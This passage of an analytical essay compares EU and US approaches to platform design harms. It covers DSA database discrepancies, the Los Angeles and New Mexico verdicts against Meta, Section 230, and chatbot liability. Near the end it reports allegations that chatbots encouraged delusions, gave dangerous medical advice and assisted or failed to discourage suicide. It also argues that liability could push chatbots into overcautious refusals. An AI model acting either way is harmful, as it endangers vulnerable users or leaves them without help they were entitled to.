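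| Platform | Decisions in the EU database | Decisions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

Facebook's and Instagram's own reports match the database fairly well. YouTube's report contains about 176 times as many decisions as the database has for it. For Snapchat, the database contains nearly 1.76 million decisions that followed a user's report of illegal content, but the company's own report contains 2,961.

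The contradictions on automation are just as large. Under the new forms, Facebook and Instagram still mark none of their database records as fully automated, which contradicts their own reports. Pinterest recorded 99% of its decisions as only partly automated, with people detecting the content, but in its report it claims very high levels of full automation. X marked practically all its records as involving no automation. According to those records, X dealt with nearly every post on the day it appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible without software.

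The software's accuracy figures can mislead even when they are correct. Facebook reports an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software finds, so by this figure it misses almost half. The two numbers are compatible because most posts break no rule. If 1,000 posts in a million break a rule, a filter that catches 520 of them and wrongly flags 22 innocent posts makes 502 mistakes, so it is right about 99.95% of all posts.

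YouTube reports a recall of 0.15% for ordinary content. Taken literally, this figure means that its software finds 15 of every 10,000 rule-breaking videos or comments, which is very unlikely to be what YouTube meant. YouTube also reports 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, although the country has only 18 million people.

These discrepancies don't prove that any company lied. Some companies may count differently in their reports and in the database, and Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X prepare its report, which is good, and its database records, which are very poor. But the discrepancies seriously hinder outside checking. A researcher who used the database to measure how much moderation X automates would conclude that it automates almost none. Someone studying whether YouTube removes more than it did a year ago could get opposite answers from the two sources.

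Agreement between them would also prove little, because the same company supplies both. The database records also leave out the posts, so nobody can use them to judge whether a removal was right. Outsiders need random samples of real posts to do that. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request data that platforms don't publish, which may be more useful than another round of standard forms.

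### Paper, design and harm

A legal duty can change what a company writes, what its product does, and what happens to people who use it. Changes in what companies write are by far the easiest to find. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) describes how TikTok's 2023 risk report listed ten risks without mentioning excessive use. TikTok added a category covering "online well-being" in 2024, after the Commission had opened its investigation. Meta's 2025 reports still had no separate category for well-being, on the grounds that it was relevant to every other risk.

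TikTok's new category is partly progress, because a company that names a danger finds it harder to deny later. But one of the measures TikTok listed against that danger was the 60-minute limit for minors, which had hardly reduced their use.

| Case | On paper | In the product | For users |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok and excessive use | New risk category in 2024 | A daily limit that teenagers can dismiss | About 1.5 minutes less a day |
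| X and checkmarks | Decision and fine in 2025 | "Premium" in place of "verified" | Unknown |
| Meta and appeals | Binding commitments in 2026 | Text box and attachments within four months | Too early to measure |
| Meta and scam advertisements | Same risk in four yearly reports | Large-scale removals | Billions of views of scams, according to the Commission |

The bottom row comes from the most recent finding. On 3 December 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had identified scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four yearly reports and that the risk had stayed largely the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (2026). Many of the advertisements used AI-generated images of famous people who had supposedly become rich through an investment. Meta rejects the finding "flat out" and says it removed more than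 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

Meta's figure is impressive, but it only measures how much Meta removed. If scammers submitted twice as many advertisements as the year before, Meta could remove far more and still show more of them to its users. The 92% leaves out every scam that Meta never removed, and many victims don't report an advertisement because they believe it. Better evidence of whether people are safer would be the share of advertisement views that went to scams, based on a random sample checked by independent experts, and the amount of money people lost to scams that began on Facebook or Instagram. Banks and the police hold some of the data on losses.

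The Commission seems to be moving in this direction. In October it accepted a plan from Temu that commits the company to "reliable metrics" of whether its measures reduce the risk of illegal goods (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). Temu will initially choose and calculate those metrics itself, so their value depends heavily on who checks them.

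### Measuring whether a feed does less harm

Test accounts provide the closest thing to an outcome measure for rabbit holes. In 2023 Amnesty and its partners set up TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-olds interested in mental health. After five or six hours, almost half the videos in their feeds were about mental health and potentially harmful. Amnesty published a second study in October 2025, after TikTok had announced further safeguards, and again found depressive and suicidal content. Dittmer (2026), who has worked on this subject for Amnesty, concludes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that quick fixes are not enough and only binding rules will work. The studies are good evidence that the problem persisted, but they can't show whether it had become rarer, because test accounts follow a script that doesn't match how most teenagers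 behave.

Data from real feeds would be better evidence. Researchers would need viewing records, with names removed, for a large random sample of minors before and after a change, and they would need to define a harmful video the same way throughout. They should also count how many teenagers are heavily exposed to such videos.

They would also need a comparison group. Suppose TikTok stopped using viewing time to rank videos, but only in the EU. In an invented result, the share of teenagers for whom videos about self-harm and despair make up more than a tenth of viewing falls from 2.0% to 1.1% in the EU, and from 2.0% to 1.7% elsewhere. The fall elsewhere must have another cause, such as a settlement in the United States or a change of fashion. If that cause had the same effect in the EU, it accounts for 0.3 percentage points of the 0.9-point fall there, and the new ranking accounts for the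 other 0.6.

Even that would measure only what teenagers see. Researchers would need surveys and health records to find out whether teenagers sleep better, feel less desperate or hurt themselves less often. Hospital admissions for self-harm are rare and have many other causes, so a real improvement might not be visible for years in a small country. Researchers should also follow the same teenagers on other apps, because a girl who leaves TikTok when its feed becomes duller may find the same videos somewhere else.

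## Does liability for design threaten free expression?

In the EU, a regulator presses platforms to redesign their feeds, while in the United States the pressure comes mostly from lawsuits by users and state governments over harm allegedly caused by platform design. If ranking, autoplay and notifications count as product features, a company may have to pay damages for designing them carelessly, as a carmaker would for faulty brakes. The companies reply that arranging posts is closer to editing a newspaper, so penalising it would restrict speech.

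### Section 230 and the First Amendment

American platforms have two main defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating a platform as "the publisher or speaker" of information provided by someone else. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a speaker's own expression against the government, and often against damages awards.

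The two defences fit together awkwardly. Section 230 covers other people's speech, while the companies' First Amendment argument treats the feed as their own.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted content moderation by large platforms. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it compiles a feed by applying its own content rules. The majority left open whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to what users do.

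Weeks later, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning against TikTok. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people film themselves choking, and her mother sued because TikTok had recommended such a video to the girl. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit held that Section 230 does not cover a platform's recommendations if the feed is the platform's own expression. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* reports that the court criticized platforms for accepting responsibility for their feeds to gain constitutional protection but disclaiming it when they could be held liable.

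The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, disagreed in April 2026, when it ended the $150 billion lawsuit that Rohingya refugees had brought over Facebook's design, which they called defective. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the judges considered what Meta would have had to do differently, not just whether the complaint was labelled "design". They held that the complaint concerned publishing, because it was about how Facebook promoted or played down users' posts, and that Section 230 barred it. But all three judges thought the earlier rulings that bound them had stretched the law too far. One of them, Marsha Berzon, would limit "publisher" to someone who decides whether to publish, withdraw or alter content, according to Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*.

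Courts have therefore treated ranking and other features in three ways.

| How the court sees the feature | Does Section 230 protect the company? | Does the First Amendment? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own expression (*Anderson*) | No | Possibly |
| Publishing other people's posts (*Doe 1*) | Yes | The court had no need to decide |
| A product feature that does harm whatever the posts contain (the Los Angeles trial) | No | No |

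### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the first trial was a 20-year-old Californian called Kaley, or K.G.M. in court papers. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. She and her mother sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, arguing that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters had hooked her as a child. She said this caused anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

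Kaley told the jury that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes she had. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes an argument in a Meta document that, to "win big with teens", the company had to bring them in as "tweens". According to Duffy's *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, other documents showed that Meta had allowed beauty filters despite concerns from employees and 18 experts.

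The companies mainly disputed causation. Meta pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and both companies stressed that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. YouTube added that her account showed only short daily use. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, answered that she often watched without logging in, and that a difficult childhood gave the companies more reason to protect her.

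The jurors had to decide whether defective design had led to Kaley's compulsive use of the apps, and whether that use was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties. They did not have to find that the apps were the only or main cause. On 25 March 2026 they found that both companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn of the risks. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Meta therefore owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million.

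A "substantial factor" test is sensible, because otherwise nobody with an unhappy home could sue. But it also makes the verdict weak evidence of how much Instagram harms teenagers in general.

Meta then asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict. It argued that Kaley had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl refused on 9 June. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of content, and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July.

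### New Mexico and the cases that followed

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of Facebook and Instagram. This case is easier to reconcile with free expression because it partly concerned Meta's own statements about its products, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims.

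The second stage of the New Mexico case went further into design. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal claim traditionally used against things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. He compared Meta to a factory whose pollution harms the whole neighbourhood (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Besides the $567 million payment, he ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on notifications, and like counts hidden by default.

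Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations, although they had been the main targets of such lawsuits. His reason was competition, not free speech. Other platforms use the same features, so restricting only Meta's would have put it at a disadvantage, according to Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026). Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, quoted in the article, says that features cause harm in combination, so the evidence against each will look weaker when researchers test them separately. Meta is appealing against this ruling, and against a separate $25 billion penalty in October over data privacy and its handling of hate speech.

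Since March, the companies have mostly settled to avoid jury trials. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* reports more than 3,300 lawsuits by young people and their families in California's state courts alone. Two plaintiffs whose test cases were due for trial settled with some companies and dropped their claims against the rest. A Kentucky school district was set to receive $27 million. On 2 November, during jury selection, two more teenagers settled with Snap, the last defendant in their case. The next test trials are due in March 2027, according to Cybernews' *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat's addictive features*.

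The largest agreements came in August, when Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $18 billion, several days into a trial it had tried and failed to stop. Of that, $5 billion depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements, which partly addresses Biedscheid's worry about competition. But settlements set no precedent, and Kaley's remains the only jury verdict on an individual's claim of addictive design.

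### Would anyone get addicted to drying paint?

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, dislikes Meta but thinks these verdicts are dangerous. In his Techdirt article *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, but where every video shows paint drying. Nobody would become addicted or sue. Masnick concludes that these features do harm only through the posts they deliver, so a lawsuit over design is really a lawsuit over content. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, whom he quotes, also finds the line between design and publishing "illusory".

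The thought experiment shows that harm needs content, but it doesn't rule out design as another cause. If a girl is shown the same videos she likes but has to tap for each new one, she may well stop at midnight instead of 2 a.m. Courts often hold someone responsible for one of several necessary causes, as with defective brakes, which injure people only when the car is driven.

Masnick's point about incentives is harder to answer. Suppose a young man's video about recovering from self-harm earns a platform two cents, and there is one chance in 100 million that it will contribute to a $6 million verdict. The expected cost is six cents, so the platform does better by removing it. This calculation leaves out the video's value to a viewer who needed it, so a company that has to pay for the harm posts do will remove too much.

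That calculation assumes that removing the video would protect the company. If juries really ignore content, removing it wouldn't help, and the company would have to change its autoplay instead. But a jury that hears about a girl's eating disorder will want to know what she was watching, and a cautious company may not trust jurors to follow an instruction to disregard it.

Design liability is a greater threat to small services. Section 230 lets a judge dismiss many cases before either side spends heavily on documents and experts. Without an early dismissal, a volunteer who runs a model railway forum could go bankrupt defending its sorting rule, even in a lawsuit they would have won. Even Snap has trouble absorbing these costs. NDTV Profit's *Snap Reaches Settlement To Avoid LA Trial In Addiction Case* cites an estimate that the litigation could cost it up to $3 billion by 2029, about a third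 of its market value. Legislators can exempt small services, as the EU did when it reserved the DSA's strictest duties for the largest platforms, but ordinary negligence law gives juries no such size threshold to apply.

### Rules that ignore what posts say

Supporters of regulation reply that a time limit, a default or a notification rule works without anyone judging what a post says. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), an American campaign group, called features that maximise engagement a "content-agnostic" choice when it welcomed a ruling from California.

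That ruling concerned a state law that requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing minors a personalised feed. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that the feeds express a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Judge Edward Davila rejected this argument in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), holding that a feed built on predictions of engagement is "merely a mirror" of the user's perceived interests. The companies have appealed, but the law remains enforceable during the appeal.

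The mirror comparison is only partly right, because the company decides whether a reply counts for five likes or ten. Still, those weights don't seem to express an opinion about any particular post. The ruling would be alarming if it let a government order platforms to hide criticism of the president, but such an order would target what people say, and users could challenge it as a restriction on their own speech.

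Ignoring content doesn't guarantee that a rule survives in court, as other parts of the same Californian law show.

| Part of the law | What happened in court |
|---|---|
| Personalised feeds for minors only with a parent's consent | Remains enforceable during the appeal |
| No notifications to minors during certain hours, by default | Davila blocked it |
| A setting that lets parents hide like counts | The Ninth Circuit blocked it as a rule about content |

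Davila blocked the notification rule in 2024 largely because it covered too little. The rule would have stopped Facebook, but not a sports website, from telling a teenager at night that her team had won. The Ninth Circuit found that the state could have encouraged websites to offer voluntary filters, a less restrictive option than the like-count rule, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*. Eleven months later, the New Mexico court ordered Meta to hide like counts from minors by default. If American judges can't agree on whether a like count is content, a company can hardly know in advance which of its features are only design.

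### An autoplay ban and an order about self-harm

The strength of the two arguments depends on the specific order. Masnick's is weak against, for example, a court order banning autoplay for users under 18. The ban treats a prayer, a make-up tutorial and a political speech alike, and a girl who wants the next video can still tap on it. A platform would gain nothing by deleting posts, because that would not help it comply. Some users will stop watching and so see less speech, but that is a small burden on expression.

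If the court orders the platform to show teenagers less self-harm content, somebody has to define such content and train software to find it. In an invented example, 10,000 videos mention self-harm and 1,000 of them encourage it. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful videos and wrongly flags 10% of the others hides 900 of each, so half of what disappears from teenagers' feeds is lawful material such as helplines and accounts of recovery. To avoid a penalty, the company would probably make the filter even stricter. Masnick's argument is strong against this order, which an American court would probably strike down unless it were very narrow.

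The order might still help the 15-year-old most. If autoplay were banned, she would see the same videos, only more slowly. It might be better to change the signals the ranking uses. The European Commission, for example, wants TikTok to stop counting viewing time. No official would then have to decide which videos are too sad. Such a rule is neutral in form, but its purpose is to change what teenagers see, so American companies would surely argue that it regulates content.

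### Whose words are a chatbot's?

The distinction between design and content almost disappears with chatbots, because their main function is to produce words. Section 230 probably offers less protection, since it covers information from "another" provider and a chatbot composes its own sentences. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* warns that features that generate new output may lose both defences.

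An early test came from Florida, where a 14-year-old boy killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother sued, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output, partly because users have a right to receive it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue and declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

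State governments have since sued too. Eight attorneys general filed suit against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

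The claim about safety promises resembles the first New Mexico case and raises few free speech problems. The claims about harmful replies are harder. Nobody at OpenAI wrote or read those replies, so it seems odd to call them the company's opinions. But the company trained the model, gave it standing instructions and sold its answers under its own name, which is a good reason to hold it responsible for them. Even if the replies count as speech, the company could still be liable, as newspapers are for their own libels.

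Users' right to receive information matters more here than any right of the chatbot. A law that stopped chatbots from criticising the government would violate that right even if a chatbot's output were nobody's speech. Liability can also make a company too cautious. If every conversation about suicide is a legal risk, the company's safest option is to have the chatbot give a helpline number and refuse to continue, which may be the wrong response to someone who has finally started talking. Narrow rules carry less of this risk. Biedscheid's order requires Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with children in New Mexico. The order regulates content, but it blocks hardly any valuable speech.

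### The human rights test

American courts first ask whether a rule targets content. If it does, the government must usually show that it has chosen the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and most such rules fail. A rule that ignores content faces a less strict test. Human rights law holds both kinds of rule to one test, which requires a clear law, a legitimate aim and necessity.

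An autoplay ban for minors should be easy to justify, because a statute can define autoplay and protecting health is a legitimate aim. A ban for adults would be harder to justify, since turning autoplay off by default is less restrictive. The order about self-harm content could also be justified if it defined the material narrowly, applied only to recommendations for minors, and let people complain if their posts lost reach.

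Clarity is a bigger problem for verdicts like the one in Los Angeles. Negligence law required Meta to take reasonable care, but Meta had no notice before March 2026 that infinite scroll might fall short of that standard. The European Court of Human Rights accepts judge-made law if people can foresee its consequences to a reasonable degree, perhaps with a lawyer's help. Meta can get that help much more easily than the volunteer with the railway forum.

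Two cases from the same court show where liability becomes excessive. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the court accepted a €320 award against a large news site for readers' comments that amounted to hate speech and incitement to violence. The next year it ruled against Hungary for holding an industry association and a news site liable for comments that were merely vulgar and offensive. It feared that such liability would lead websites to close their comment sections.

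The human rights test also makes the dispute over whose speech a feed is less important. Only individuals hold rights under the Covenant, so Meta cannot invoke it to defend its ranking, though users can invoke their own right to seek and receive information. (Companies do have free speech rights under the separate European Convention on Human Rights.)

### Evidence that liability leads to over-removal

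There is good evidence that companies facing liability for content remove lawful material. In 2004 Bits of Freedom posted a text by a nineteenth-century Dutch author with ten internet providers, then sent each a bogus copyright complaint. Seven removed the text, although its copyright had expired long before. Jennifer Urban and colleagues (2016) studied a sample of real copyright complaints, mostly to Google, and found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity.

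The closest thing to a natural experiment began in 2018, when the US Congress removed part of Section 230's protection for websites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Within days, Craigslist closed its entire US personals section, including ads from people looking for a date. The law led the company to remove a lot of lawful speech, even though federal prosecutors had used its new criminal offence only once by March 2021, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

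The Future of Free Speech, a research group, reported in 2024 that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments it examined on Facebook and YouTube pages in France, Germany and Sweden were lawful. These popular figures don't show that fear of liability caused the deletions, because platforms also delete spam and insults under their own rules, and the pages' owners may have removed some comments.

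All these findings concern liability for what users post. They support Masnick if design liability turns out to amount to content liability, but otherwise have little relevance. The changes Meta has had to make so far mildly support the other side, because they are mainly time limits, defaults and controls on contact. However, courts and attorneys general imposed or negotiated those changes, and it is harder to see what companies do quietly to avoid future lawsuits.

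### Testing whether juries ignore content

The Supreme Court may eventually decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations, but a decision wouldn't show how companies behave. An experiment with mock juries could test the assumption Kuhl's ruling depends on. Several thousand people would read about a girl who used an app for six hours a day and became depressed. The app's features, her hours and her medical history would be the same for everyone, but some would read that she watched videos about extreme dieting and others that she watched videos about baking. All participants would be told to ignore content.

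If 60% found the company liable in the baking version and 62% in the dieting version, the instruction would seem to work, and removing diet videos would gain the company almost nothing. If the figures were 25% and 70%, Masnick and Goldman would be right in practice, regardless of the law on design.

Researchers should also track what happens to lawful posts. They could agree on a large set of videos about recovery, eating disorders and sexuality, and compare how often teenagers in the United States and Canada see them before and after a company changes its design. They should measure these videos as a share of everything teenagers watch, since a time limit reduces all viewing. If the share fell only where the company faced liability, this would be strong evidence of over-removal. For small services, researchers could record legal costs, insurance premiums and closures, including forums that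 shut down without being sued.
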